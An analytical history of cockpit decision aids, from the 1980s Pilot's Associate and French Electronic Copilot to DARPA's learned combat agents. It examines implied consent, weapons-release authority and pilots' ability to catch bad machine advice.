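In Emerson and Reising's account, implied consent covers countermeasures. The pilot's order to attack a new target lets the machine select weapons, but they do not mention releasing them. The French and British descriptions also include no permission for the machine to fire. Catford writes that the Mission Management Aid's proposals for weapons, countermeasures and route "are fed to the appropriate aircraft systems". The pilot could reject all or part of the plan, so this probably meant preparing those systems to carry out whatever he accepted, though Catford does not give the order of events.

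The principles of the Pilot's Associate are more ambiguous. They allow a pilot to approve "plans" by his actions and make no exception for plans that include weapons. Lizza and colleagues expected the system to free the pilot to concentrate on flying and using his weapons, which suggests that he would fire them. These statements give no evidence that the system could release a weapon on implied consent, but they contain no rule against it.

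The earlier proposals left similar gaps. Steinberg's automatic system, which included weapons, remained a paper design, and Frankovich and colleagues did not say in their summary whether the reactions their threat expert could carry out by itself included firing a weapon.

Warships had already gone further. George Brander of Britain's Admiralty Research Establishment told the 1990 workshop about the Principal Warfare Officer, who directs the ship's fighting from its operations room on the captain's behalf. He said that many of the ship's individual sensor and weapon systems were becoming autonomous while the officer kept the authority to veto them, and he offered this as a model for a fighter cockpit. The comparison is limited because the officer might have up to thirty people in the room watching the sensors and weapons, while a pilot in a single-seat aircraft has to notice for himself when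 to use the veto.

### When a manoeuvre counts as an answer

Approval by action was meant to save the pilot from pressing a button to tell the machine what he was obviously already doing. The software had to infer his intentions, and Lockheed's team used the plan and goal graph for this. If the system recommended a turn west and the pilot turned west, it could treat the turn as approval and start on the rest of the plan.

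In the invented engagement, the rest of that plan was to jam contact A's radar if necessary. If the pilot turns west only to avoid a radio mast, the software still records the plan as approved and prepares the jammer, though the pilot may not even have seen the recommendation. Twenty seconds later, A's radar sweeps across the aircraft and the jammer starts transmitting, which reveals the aircraft's presence to an enemy who had not detected it.

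He could catch this mistake before it did harm if the display showed "west plan accepted, jammer ready" when he began the turn. Lizza and colleagues required the system to notify the pilot of key events, but he had to define those events himself, so he would have needed to include inferred approvals. Once he noticed the mistake, he could reject the plan explicitly. Under the principles, this should take little effort, but they do not cover how the system would undo steps it had already taken.

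Some steps are easy to undo. The pilot can turn back to his old heading, and the software can restore the old route. He can switch off the jammer, though the enemy may have learned something by then. Flares cannot be recovered once released, and a pilot may have no way to call back a missile. A sensible design would therefore count a manoeuvre as approval only for the steps that the pilot could easily reverse, and ask him directly about the others.

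Human crews have the same problem but more ways to correct it. A discussion group at the 1990 workshop pointed out that crew members communicate a lot by gesture, and that "a glance is a high bandwidth channel" which a pilot and a machine do not share. A navigator who was unsure why the pilot had turned could look at him or ask.

### The French case for proposing

France's Electronic Copilot project took the most explicit position on consent. René Amalberti of CERMA, a French aerospace medicine research centre, and Gilles Champigneux of the aircraft maker Dassault described the system at the 1990 workshop. It would only propose decisions, which the pilot would be free to refuse, or present information to help him decide. Dassault intended it for aircraft of 2000 to 2010, and the project was moving from a feasibility study to exploratory development.

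Amalberti and Champigneux wanted machines to take over tedious and repetitive tasks. They wrote that if a computer could always select the best solution, aviation's normal practice was to connect it directly to the aircraft and leave the pilot out. But artificial intelligence for tactical decisions was imperfect and likely to remain so. They argued that it should therefore propose solutions, and that pilots had to keep the ability to judge them. Pilots also had to understand how the system reasoned, or they might come to believe in it blindly.

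A four-year study of French pilots flying fast, low missions into enemy territory supported this argument. The pilots spent 50 to 65 minutes preparing for flights of 45 to 60 minutes, and solved many potential problems before take-off. Experts and novices could plan quite different routes for the same mission, because each pilot chose landmarks he expected to find. A single best route would therefore have suited some pilots badly, even if a computer had calculated it correctly.

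The study also found that experts and novices treated guidance differently. Just before the target, a radar threat made all the pilots leave their planned route. The experts then returned to the planned direction of attack, which meant ignoring the navigation system for 10 to 30 seconds while it kept pointing straight at the target. The novices followed the pointer, which did not account for tactics, and flew directly to the target.

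This guidance was an ordinary navigation aid, and the novices may simply have found it hard to rejoin the planned route. Even so, the observation weakens the idea that a right of refusal protects everyone equally, because every pilot was free to ignore the pointer but only the experts knew when to do so. Amalberti and Champigneux concluded that more intelligent guidance would probably have helped the novices. That is plausible, but its advice would also have been harder for them to question than a pointer.

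To make its advice easier to judge, the Electronic Copilot was meant to filter its information to stay as close as possible to the pilot's own reasoning, even if this could rule out the solution a computer would rate highest. A novice may well be safer with a slightly worse plan that he understands than with a better one he can't follow. But a pilot who has misread the situation may get advice that fits his mistake.

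They also saw an engineering advantage in leaving the decision to the pilot. If the system and the pilot worked out a solution together, the software would not have to meet the usual standard of always producing the best one. This is a reasonable way to make an imperfect system useful, but the case for trusting the software then depends partly on the pilot's judgement, and it fails if he has no time to judge.

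### A hundred seconds

Two aircraft 60 kilometres apart and closing at 600 metres a second meet in 100 seconds, but the enemy can fire before then. If the enemy's missile has a range of 30 kilometres, the pilot has 50 seconds to decide and act. The following times are invented, apart from the two seconds for computation, which the 1990 workshop considered fast enough for a person reading advice.

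| Step | Time | Distance left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the aircraft and establish a steady track | 12 seconds | 52.8 km |
| Compute a recommendation | 2 seconds | 51.6 km |
| Read it | 6 seconds | 48 km |
| Check it | 25 seconds | 33 km |
| Accept it and act | 5 seconds | 30 km |

In 25 seconds, the pilot could make a useful check, such as asking a controller whether any friendly aircraft are in the area or looking at the confidence level the software gives for the other aircraft's identity. Reading two alternative plans at six seconds each would leave him 13 seconds. Low flying would also interrupt him. In the French study, pilots returned to immediate flying tasks every 20 to 30 seconds and could think about tactics only when the aircraft was stable.

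The pilot has only the time left over from the other steps to check the recommendation. If the Pilot's Associate ran at the speed of its first two major demonstrations, the recommendation would take 12 seconds, leaving 15 for the check. If the radar detected the enemy at 40 kilometres instead of 60, the pilot would have less than 17 seconds before coming within range. The other four steps take 25 seconds, so he would be about eight seconds late even if he skipped the check.

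An incoming missile leaves even less time. If the aircraft's sensors detect it 10 kilometres away and it is closing at 1,000 metres a second, it arrives in 10 seconds. If detection, computation, reading and acting take seven seconds, the pilot has three left to judge the advice, and he may need those to turn. Asking for his approval would delay the response and add very little judgement, so the argument for implied consent is strong for countermeasures.

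A pilot short of time can often gain some by turning away, so a shortage of time does not by itself justify letting the machine fire at the other aircraft. If each aircraft is flying at 300 metres a second, a 5 g turn reverses the pilot's course in about 20 seconds, after which the two stop closing unless the other aircraft speeds up. Turning away uses fuel and may delay the attack, but the pilot can turn back if the other aircraft proves to be friendly. Designers could therefore let the machine act by itself to gain time but still require the pilot's explicit consent to launch a missile. This would not help a pilot who detected the other aircraft too late to turn, or who was defending something he could not leave.

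### Was the pilot always in charge?

In April 1987, representatives of the US Air Force presented a paper on future cockpits to the Royal Aeronautical Society in London and the Ergonomics Society in Swansea. According to Wright Laboratory, both audiences asked whether the pilot was always in charge, whether a pilot and a machine could really be a team, and why anyone needed the pilot at all. These questions led to the 1988 workshop, titled "Can They Work Together?" The American, British and German air forces held the second workshop in Ingolstadt in September 1990.

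*Cockpit Automation*, a paper that addressed concerns about the pilot's role beside an electronic crewmember, argued that the two could work as a team rather than as adversaries. Calling them a team did not settle who had the final say, and workshop participants disagreed about what the pilot's job should be.

The word "team" did not settle who had the final say, and people at the workshops disagreed about what the pilot's job should be.

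Amalberti and Champigneux hoped that pilots, once relieved of routine work, would become true "managers". Lizza and colleagues wanted nearly the opposite. They wrote that an early idea of the pilot as a systems manager, who monitored the machine and approved or disapproved its recommendations, had been "reversed entirely" in the Pilot's Associate. People were poorly suited to monitoring and had little motivation for it, so the machine should monitor the pilot and leave him free to fight. This is a serious objection to asking for explicit consent too often, because a pilot who has had to approve fifty minor actions may approve an important one without thinking.

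The discussion groups at Ingolstadt did not agree either. One group debated at length whether the pilot should have to confirm each transfer of a task. A participant suggested that air forces had developed single-seat cockpits largely because two people could confuse or usurp each other's responsibilities. If so, an electronic crewmember might bring the problem back. Someone objected that a military chain of command had no place for an "associate", though others disputed this.

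Another group concluded that "we cannot expect the pilot to be in control in all circumstances", given what these systems would have to do. It recognised that aircrew were naturally worried about this and said that nobody had yet dealt successfully with levels of authority.

Some of the disagreement came from two meanings of "in charge". A ship's captain is in charge even while the warfare officer fights the ship, because the captain gives the orders and can overrule the officer. In this sense, Lizza and colleagues could say that the pilot was in charge even when he did not know which tasks the machine was doing. The discussion group meant control over each action as it happened, and the timing of an incoming missile supports its conclusion.

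A pilot can have enough authority over flares without controlling each release, if he has agreed to sensible rules. This is a much weaker safeguard for a missile launch, because he may learn of a mistake only when it is too late to overrule it. The group thought that policy-makers would have to address levels of authority as much as researchers would. Engineers could build a system to ask for consent, wait for a veto or act at once, but an air force would have to decide which of these it would accept for each weapon.

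## Did people catch the machine's bad advice in experiments?

Asking for the pilot's approval prevents a mistake only if he notices that the advice is wrong. The early demonstrations of the Pilot's Associate could not test whether pilots would notice. Some of the best evidence from the period comes from civil aviation, where researchers gave airline pilots a planning computer that recommended a poor route around thunderstorms. The computer showed its recommendation automatically to ten of the pilots, and four of them took it, although they had plenty of time and were not in combat.

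### A filter for finished answers

In 1985 David Woods, a researcher at Westinghouse, criticized the practice of asking a person to accept or reject a computer's answer. In *Cognitive Technologies*, he imagined a typical expert system of the time. The user starts a session and supplies the facts the program asks for. The program then offers a solution, which the user accepts or overrides, perhaps after asking for an explanation.

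Woods observed that this leaves the person to collect data for the machine and filter out its poor solutions. The designers have concentrated on making the program's answers usually correct, and have thought much less about how anyone would recognise the wrong ones.

He also argued that this arrangement puts the user in a responsibility/authority double-bind. The user is responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to override the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject its recommendation. If wrongly overriding the machine would have serious consequences, the user may stop overriding it altogether. Another user may decide that the machine is unreliable and reject everything, so that neither is judging the individual case. People who refer a problem to a human specialist usually hand over the responsibility along with the authority, but a pilot cannot do that with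 a computer.

A careful user could work out an answer independently and compare it with the machine's. This may catch errors, but the machine then saves no time, because the user has to do the whole job. Woods quoted a description of chip designers who had this problem with a program that laid out circuits. When it left five wires unconnected, the engineer had to fix them without knowing why the program had put anything where it did, and so had to rethink the design from the beginning. A pilot who rejects a complete attack plan in the middle of a fight is in much the same position.

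Woods acknowledged that very little was known about how well people filter another decision-maker's solutions, or how much expertise they need to do it. But he thought a person and a machine working together this way might do worse than the machine alone.

### When the pilot's check helps

An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 good and 100 bad. The pilot accepts 95 per cent of the good ones and rejects 40 per cent of the bad ones. Assume for now that he always does the right thing after rejecting bad advice and the wrong thing after rejecting good advice.

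| | Good advice (900) | Bad advice (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot accepts | 855 right actions | 60 wrong actions |
| Pilot rejects | 45 wrong actions | 40 right actions |

The pilot catches 40 of the machine's mistakes but adds 45 of his own, so together they are right 895 times out of 1,000. The machine alone would have been right 900 times.

To find when his check helps, let *p* be the share of the machine's advice that is right, *a* the share of good advice he accepts and *r* the share of bad advice he rejects. The pair is right with probability *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*. This is higher than *p* when:

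(1 − *p*)*r* > *p*(1 − *a*), or equivalently *r* / (1 − *a*) > *p* / (1 − *p*)

The left side of the second form is how many times as likely he is to reject bad advice as good advice. The right side is the odds that a piece of advice is right. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, those odds are nine to one, so his check is worth having only if he is more than nine times as likely to reject bad advice as good. This pilot is only eight times as likely, because he rejects 40 per cent of the bad advice and 5 per cent of the good. If he rejected 46 per cent of the bad advice, his check would just be worth having.

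A better machine makes the test harder to pass, as the same pilot's results with three machines show.

| Machine alone is right | Times more often he must reject bad advice than good | Pair is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 78.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 89.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.45% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because a pilot who had seen the machine succeed 99 times in 100 would reject less of its good advice. He would probably also reject less of its bad advice.

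The pair's score also depends on what is assumed to happen after the pilot rejects advice. If he finds the right action only half the time after rejecting bad advice, the score with the 90 per cent machine falls to 87.5 per cent. But rejecting good advice does no harm if he has another good option.

The calculation also counts all errors equally, although some are more serious than others when a weapon is involved. The pilot refuses 40 of the 100 bad recommendations and follows the other 60, but he also refuses 45 good ones. His check is therefore worth having if following a bad recommendation is more than 1.125 times (45/40) as harmful as refusing a good one.

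For a missile launch, following bad advice may mean killing a friendly crew, while refusing good advice often means losing a chance to attack. Most people would consider the first mistake far more than 1.125 times as bad as the second, so a check that lowers overall accuracy can still be right for weapons. For flares, refusing good advice is the worse mistake because it can kill the pilot. Even for weapons, the check is poor protection, since this pilot would approve 60 of every 100 mistaken recommendations to fire.

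### Thirty airline pilots and a bad route

Measuring how often people catch bad advice requires giving them advice that is known to be wrong. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (1987), Roth, Bennett and Woods studied technicians using an expert system. Smith, McCoy and colleagues studied a situation closer to the combat pilot's in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*. They had 30 commercial pilots from eight airlines reroute simulated flights to avoid bad weather. The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially.

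The researchers built three versions of a planning system and assigned ten pilots to each at random:

- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a map and the computer worked out the best altitudes, the fuel and the arrival time.
- In the on-request version, he could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, he had all these tools, and the computer also displayed a recommended route as soon as it found a problem with the original one.

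Each pilot spent about an hour and a half learning the system and about as long on four cases, thinking aloud as he worked. The computer gave reasonable advice in three of the cases. The researchers chose the other, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the computer's advice for it was poor.

Thunderstorms were scattered across the route. Some reached 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could not fly above 33,000. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it recommended an eastern route between two large storms, which might well have grown and joined together. A western route was better, but the computer suggested it only if the pilot allowed light turbulence and rain.

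| Version | Pilots who chose a poor plan |
|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 |
| On request | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 |

Smith and colleagues stress that the automatic design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan as the sketching design did, but that is a difference of three pilots (four versus one). If five of the 20 pilots in these two groups would have chosen badly with either design, dividing the 20 at random would still put four or more of those five in the automatic group about 15 per cent of the time.

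The middle figure, 3 of 10 for the on-request version, is even less reliable. *Enroute Flight Planning* (Smith and McCoy, 1991), a progress report written when 27 pilots had taken part, gives 4 of 10 for the automatic version, 1 of 7 for sketching and 0 of 9 for the on-request version. Adding one pilot could not change 0 of 9 to 3 of 10, so the researchers presumably changed what they counted as a poor plan. The figure for the automatic version is the same in both reports.

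"Automation bias" is the tendency to follow a machine's advice in place of one's own check of the evidence, but these four pilots seem to have done more than accept the computer's suggestion. The automatic group explored more kinds of route in this case than either of the other groups. Several of its pilots worked out the western route themselves, rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end, and went back to the computer's route. They showed no sign of considering what would happen on the eastern route if the forecast was wrong.

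According to Smith and McCoy, the four pilots in the automatic group concluded in the debriefing that their choice had been very poor. They evidently knew enough to recognise the error but had not applied that knowledge when choosing. Smith and colleagues considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, and the debriefing supports that view. The pilots did check, but they examined the alternative more critically than the recommendation and accepted the recommendation by default.

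Another case suggests how this happens. A line of storms blocked a flight from Oregon to Illinois, and the sensible way round was to the north. Pilots who sketched their own route had to look closely at the map to decide where to turn back towards the destination. They could then see that the shortest path passed close to the storms, and six of the ten chose a wider detour. Most of the pilots who had the computer find a route viewed it on a map of the whole country and thought it seemed fine. The route was reasonable, but they missed the detail that would have made them think about the forecast.

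Having pilots do more of the work did not reliably produce good plans either. When the wind favoured going north of a storm, four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the map of the winds. On the San Antonio flight, one sketching pilot went so far round the storms that he used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed. Another built the bad eastern route himself by choosing each waypoint to avoid the nearest storm, without ever comparing the two routes as a whole.

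Smith and McCoy therefore thought "keep the person in the loop" was too vague to be much use as a design rule. The usual argument for keeping a person involved is that designers fail to foresee some situations and make mistakes in others, but the person makes mistakes too. Smith and McCoy wanted designers to work out which situations could arise and how the computer and the person would each perform in them.

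In the fourth case, a single large storm stood over Dallas, and the computer recommended passing north of it. Of the 27 pilots in the progress report, 15 preferred north, nine preferred south and three wanted to fly over the top. Going south used about 2 per cent more fuel but kept the aircraft clear of the storm, which was drifting north. Smith and colleagues had no objective way to say who was right, so a pilot's rejection of the recommendation can't be counted as either catching an error or making one.

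The airline pilots spent about 20 minutes on each case, while the fighter pilot in the earlier example of two approaching aircraft had 25 seconds for the check. Less time would probably make the check worse, although a fighter pilot might recognise bad tactical advice more quickly than an airline pilot recognises a risky forecast. Each airline pilot also saw only four problems, so the study cannot show how carefully they would have checked the computer after a hundred good recommendations in a row.

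### Confident machines

British Aerospace's test pilots wanted the machine to state how sure it was of an aircraft's identity, but an experiment suggests this carries a risk. *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994) reports that when an automated system for diagnosing problems displayed higher confidence, people examined fewer pieces of information and were more likely to accept its diagnosis, including when it was wrong.

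If a machine is right 95 per cent of the time when it displays 95 per cent confidence, it makes sense for a busy person to spend less effort checking those answers and more on the doubtful ones. But this helps only if the figure is accurate. If an enemy's deception had raised the figure, the pilot would put the least effort into checking an answer that especially needed it.

Designers could test whether pilots miss more errors when the display shows high confidence by giving them wrong identifications at high and low confidence and comparing how many they caught. An average over all the advice could hide the problem, because a display that helps in many ordinary cases can raise the average while making the rare errors shown with high confidence harder to notice.

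### Liking a system and catching its errors

Designers of the period often asked whether users would accept an expert system, meaning whether they would adopt its answers. Woods thought this was the wrong question. He cited a proposal for a medical program that would let doctors enter the facts they considered important, even if the program did not use them. This could not have improved the program's advice, though it might well have made doctors more willing to follow it.

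The airline study shows that pilots can like a planning system without catching its errors. One pilot said of its likely users, "You'd have to kill guys to get them off of it." Another compared using it to delegating responsibility. They had good reasons to like it, since it did tedious calculations for them and most of the plans they made with it were sound. But if the researchers had collected only opinions, they would have missed the most important problem with the design.

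Mark Hicks and Ian Ross collected only opinions in their British Aerospace study, which Wright Laboratory published. They used questionnaires and structured interviews to find out how much eight test pilots would let a machine do, then sorted the answers into ten categories, from the pilot doing everything to the machine acting by itself.

The pilots generally welcomed automatic engine controls and pre-flight checks. They thought automatic defensive equipment was a good idea, but worried that watching for enemy tricks might add to their work. All eight opposed letting the equipment put the aircraft into an evasive turn without warning. They agreed that the pilot must release the weapons himself, even if the machine flew the attack.

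These answers are useful for deciding what to build, but they do not show whether a pilot would notice a bad recommendation before releasing a weapon, because the pilots had no recommendations to judge. Hicks and Ross cautioned that pilots' opinions "may be wrong" and would probably change. They also thought that such experienced pilots might be warier of automation than those just joining squadrons.

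The pilots reasonably demanded repeated trials before they would trust a machine. But knowing that a machine has a good record does little to help a pilot spot which new recommendation is wrong, and may lead the pilot to stop checking.

### Riley's model of trust

Victor Riley of Honeywell tried to put trust into equations at the same workshop. He defined trust as the pilot's estimate of the probability that the machine's next decision will be correct, and self-confidence as the same estimate for the pilot's own next decision. "Compliance" was the probability that the pilot would hand the decision to the machine. In one version of the model:

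Compliance = √((1 − self-confidence) × trust)

System accuracy = pilot's accuracy + compliance × (machine's accuracy − pilot's accuracy)

Suppose the pilot alone is right 70 per cent of the time and the machine 90 per cent. If his self-confidence is 0.6 and his trust in the machine is 0.8, compliance is √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.57, and pilot and machine together are right about 81 per cent of the time. If an enemy then fools the sensors and the machine's accuracy drops to 40 per cent, the pilot will not know immediately. Until his trust changes, they will be right only about 53 per cent of the time, much worse than the pilot alone.

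Riley assumed that trust falls faster than it rises, and that it changes more slowly as the pilot gains experience with the machine. Both assumptions seem plausible. The second effect could be dangerous, because a pilot with hundreds of good flights behind him would take longer to recognise that the machine had begun to fail.

According to the model, a pilot may also rely on a machine he does not trust. If his trust is 0.4 and his self-confidence is 0.8, compliance is about 0.28. If a heavy workload cuts his self-confidence to 0.2, compliance rises to about 0.57 even though his trust has not changed, so his approval would mainly reflect his workload.

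These were hypotheses that Riley drew from research on trust, risk and probability judgements, much of it about relations between people. He chose some of the model's constants arbitrarily and wrote that it still had to be tested on people using machines. He also could not tell from the studies he reviewed whether pilots would rely on the machine more or less when the risk was high, which is perhaps the most important question for weapons.

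The formula for system accuracy also assumes that the pilot is as likely to follow the machine when it is wrong as when it is right. Since compliance lies between 0 and 1, the result always falls between the pilot's accuracy and the machine's. In the example with 1,000 recommendations, however, the pilot was eight times as likely to reject bad advice as good, and if he had been somewhat better at telling them apart, the pair would have been more accurate than the machine alone. Riley's model describes how much a pilot relies on a machine but leaves out his ability to tell when he should not.

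### Explanations, alternatives and criticism

The most familiar remedy was to have the machine explain its advice. Expert systems could already list the rules behind a conclusion, but Woods pointed out that this list usually justified the answer. He asked whether different kinds of explanation would help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but had no data to answer the question. The test pilots doubted that seeing a machine's premises would make them trust it, but this does not show whether seeing the premises would help them find mistakes.

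The San Antonio flight shows why an ordinary explanation could fail. The computer could have accurately reported that the forecast showed no rain or turbulence on the eastern route. That would have made the recommendation more persuasive without revealing that the program did not account for the chance of the forecast being wrong. A more useful explanation would include the program's assumptions and omissions, though engineers can list only the omissions they know about.

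Smith and colleagues suggested showing alternatives, such as the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to compare them. They did not test this, and they warned that pilots might consider only the routes on the screen and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them were bad. Their results give some reason to doubt the idea, because several pilots had found the good western route before they chose the bad one. Seeing both routes would help only if the pilots applied the same standards to each.

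They also proposed that the computer warn the pilot when a route passed too close to a developing problem, or withhold the route. This is less ambitious than programming the computer to reason about uncertain forecasts, since a fixed safety margin around each storm might be enough. A wide enough margin would have caught the error on the San Antonio flight, but a very wide one would also rule out many good routes.

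Woods preferred to reverse the roles, so that the user would decide what to do and the machine would criticise the plan, pointing out a missing requirement, a side effect or a relevant fact that the user might have forgotten. Researchers were already developing medical programs of this kind. In support, Woods cited studies by Alty and Coombs of advisers who helped people use a university's computers. In the unsatisfactory consultations, the adviser asked for some facts and then announced a solution, often to a slightly different problem from the user's. In the better ones, adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was.

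That evidence concerns human advisers, and people who already knew something about computers. The closest comparison in the airline study is the sketching version, in which pilots made their own plans and the computer calculated the consequences and could warn them that a route would use up all the fuel. Only one of the ten pilots chose a poor plan on the San Antonio flight, but the group missed the most efficient routes more often. The result is encouraging for Woods's idea, though this version did much less than he had in mind.

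In a fighter, the pilot might select a target and the computer might warn him that nobody had identified it. An unnecessary warning would delay him by a few seconds. A missed warning would leave him no worse off than having no computer, unless he had come to treat the absence of a warning as approval. The method would suit a decision to fire better than defence against an unseen missile, because a pilot who had not seen the missile would have no plan for the computer to check.

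## How did later cockpit systems change the pilot's part?

After the Pilot's Associate ended in 1992, designers let machines do more without asking the pilot. At first the machines rearranged the pilot's displays, and eventually they flew the aircraft into a firing position. The US Army took the first step with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million research contract that was then its largest commitment to research and development. The Army wanted an associate for a future two-pilot attack and scout helicopter and planned to demonstrate it in flight.

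Miller (1999), in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, wrote that the project was extending the Air Force's work on the Pilot's Associate. The project's software combined sensor data, assessed the threats and the aircraft's condition, and ran six planners, for routes, survival, communications, sensors, attack and reconnaissance. The planners only made suggestions, but the Cockpit Information Manager controlled the displays without needing approval.

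### Rearranging the cockpit

The information manager used a task network, a model of every task the crew might perform and the different ways of performing it. Outside events and the pilots' own actions started and finished tasks. Whenever the set of active tasks changed, the software went through four steps:

1. It chose who should do each task, from the combinations of pilot, copilot and machine that the pilots had authorised.
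2. It looked up the information each task required and chose screens, symbols and sounds to present it.
3. It estimated the crew's workload and scored the arrangement, with penalties for missing information or departing from what the pilots expected.
4. If it had time, it tried other arrangements, then sent the best one to the displays.

Miller illustrates this with a two-minute scenario. A helicopter is flying to its objective when an unexpected threat appears. The software starts a task called "actions on contact", removes most of the navigation symbols from the map, adds the threat and the area it can hit, and zooms in. When the crew decides to attack, the copilot may see a weapons page in place of the flight page. The software recommends a position to attack from and explains the recommendation with scores on nine criteria.

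The software could also infer a threat from the pilot's actions when no sensor had detected one. If someone on the ground fired a rifle at the helicopter, the pilot might swerve, point a weapon and make a radio call, and the software would recognise this pattern as contact with an enemy.

People at the 1990 workshop had worried that software would misread a pilot's intent, and the Army's project addressed this simply. Four small buttons on each pilot's panel showed the software's estimate of the general mission context and of the pilot's, the copilot's and its own tasks. The pilot could press a button to correct an estimate. This was a real improvement on the Pilot's Associate, though the buttons showed only each one's most important task.

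This affected the evidence the crew would use to decide whether to fire, though none of it fired a weapon. Suppose the software wrongly infers an attack and removes from the copilot's map a symbol that would have made him doubt the target. He still has full authority over the weapon, but nobody has asked him to approve the change. Miller accepted that designers might sometimes sacrifice even the operator's autonomy for a faster reaction.

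### What eight pilots thought of it

Boeing tested the system in a full-mission simulator in February and March 1998. Four crews of two took part, after training for an average of about 11 hours in the simulator and 14 in a classroom. Each crew flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of an hour or more, half of them with the associate and half with only the helicopter's other advanced equipment. The early demonstrations of the Pilot's Associate had not included such a comparison.

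The published results are the pilots' opinions, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5:

- Three of the four display functions reached the target that the researchers had set beforehand, an average of 3.5.
- Pilots thought the software "frequently" recognised contact with an enemy when it should have (4.15), but also started that task by mistake somewhere between "seldom" and "now and then" (2.40).
- They rated the four buttons between 4.0 and 4.4 for usefulness.
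- Their reported workload was 46 points with the associate and 57 without it, a statistically significant difference.
- Their ratings of their own performance on the workload questionnaire did not differ significantly.

All eight pilots could have turned off any of the display functions, but they left them on throughout the full missions. Miller took this as a sign of trust. It is good evidence that the functions, unlike many cockpit aids, were not a nuisance. But the airline pilots who accepted a bad route had also liked their computer, so pilots' approval of a system doesn't show that they will catch its mistakes.

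Miller worked for Honeywell and reported on software he had helped develop. Measurements of the crews' performance were still being analyzed. The simulation left out the function that divided tasks between the crew and the machine, because of time and cost, so the study tested a machine that rearranged displays but not one that took over tasks.

One fault Miller wanted to correct before the flight demonstration was the software's difficulty in telling an unexpected contact from a deliberate attack. A crew carrying out a planned attack might therefore have found the cockpit arranged for an unexpected contact just when they needed to concentrate on the target.

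### A German assistant for transport crews

Germany's Crew Assistant Military Aircraft, or CAMA, helped crews of transport aircraft fly low through defended territory to drop cargo. *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (Lenz and Onken, 2000) describes a planner that combined known missile sites with terrain data and calculated a low-risk route in a few seconds. The crew could accept, modify or reject the route. The system had no part in releasing weapons.

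CAMA also monitored the pilot by comparing his actions with a model of correct procedure and a model of his personal habits. It classified any unexpected difference as either an error or a change of intent. It warned him of errors and proposed corrections. If his intent had changed, it altered its plan to match, so he did not have to explain the change.

This is close to the critic that Woods preferred. But the same action can be an error or a decision. A pilot who leaves an approved corridor may have misread the map, or may have seen a hill that offers better cover. If CAMA classifies the error as a decision, it will plan a new route to fit it and give no warning.

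Ten German Air Force pilots flew three simulated missions each in 1997 and 1998, and rated CAMA well for safety, efficiency and survival. The ratings do not measure how many of the pilots' errors CAMA correctly identified. Flight experiments followed in March 2000.

### From written rules to learned policies

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme tested whether software could fly an aircraft in combat. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, a program defeated a human pilot in a simulated F-16. In December 2022, programs from several organisations flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. According to Popular Science's *Why DARPA put AI at the controls of a fighter jet*, the pilot in the front seat ran the tests while another in the back monitored safety.

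Agents of this kind, which are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, usually learn by reinforcement learning. An agent's policy is the function that turns the current situation into an action. Engineers give the agent a numerical reward for good results in a simulator, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the policy to make actions that lead to higher rewards more likely, so the engineers do not write the policy as rules. When the policy is a neural network, the finished version consists of a very large set of numbers.

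Choosing the reward raises the same question as choosing the tactical value function in the British COMTAC system. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and loses 5 if its own aircraft is destroyed. With the invented figures used earlier for COMTAC, the cautious option scores 0.2 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.10 points and the bold one 1.1 − 5 × 0.15 = 0.35, so training would favour boldness. If the penalty were 10 points, the cautious option would score 0 and the bold one −0.4, so training would favour caution. A COMTAC user could change the value placed on the aircraft and get a new ranking at once, but a trained agent would normally need retraining unless its designers had made that value one of its inputs.

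The X-62A flew autonomously in a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, with a pilot aboard in case it failed. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, later rode in it at more than 550 miles an hour. The ride showed official confidence in the aircraft, though one flight is little evidence of its reliability.

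ACE also led to the conversion of ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) describes equipment that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. After handing over control, the pilot does not approve each turn, but he watches and can take the aircraft back, which gives him a veto.

### Harder to inspect, easier to test

An engineer could read rule R4 to learn why the invented missile program recommended chaff. A learned policy might also release chaff and turn hard, but it would contain no line corresponding to R4. Engineers can study which inputs affect its choices, though this is slower and less certain than reading a rule. A learned policy also has no direct equivalent of the list of rules that an expert system could show the pilot.

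The loss is smaller than it first seems, because reading several hundred rules one at a time did not show how they would behave together. Readable rules did help when something went wrong, because an engineer could find and change the rule responsible.

Testing became much easier because simulations became much faster. The Pilot's Associate took three hours to work through a half-hour mission. Antoine Bordes of the German firm Helsing estimates in Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* that the company's agent gained the equivalent of 50 pilot-years of experience in a few hours. At that speed, engineers can test an agent in thousands of fights and count its mistakes.

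If a program gets through *n* independent trials without failing, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 simulated fights without a failure, that limit is about one in a thousand. But it applies only to fights like those in the simulator, and Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said that the 2022 flights had differed in some ways from the simulations.

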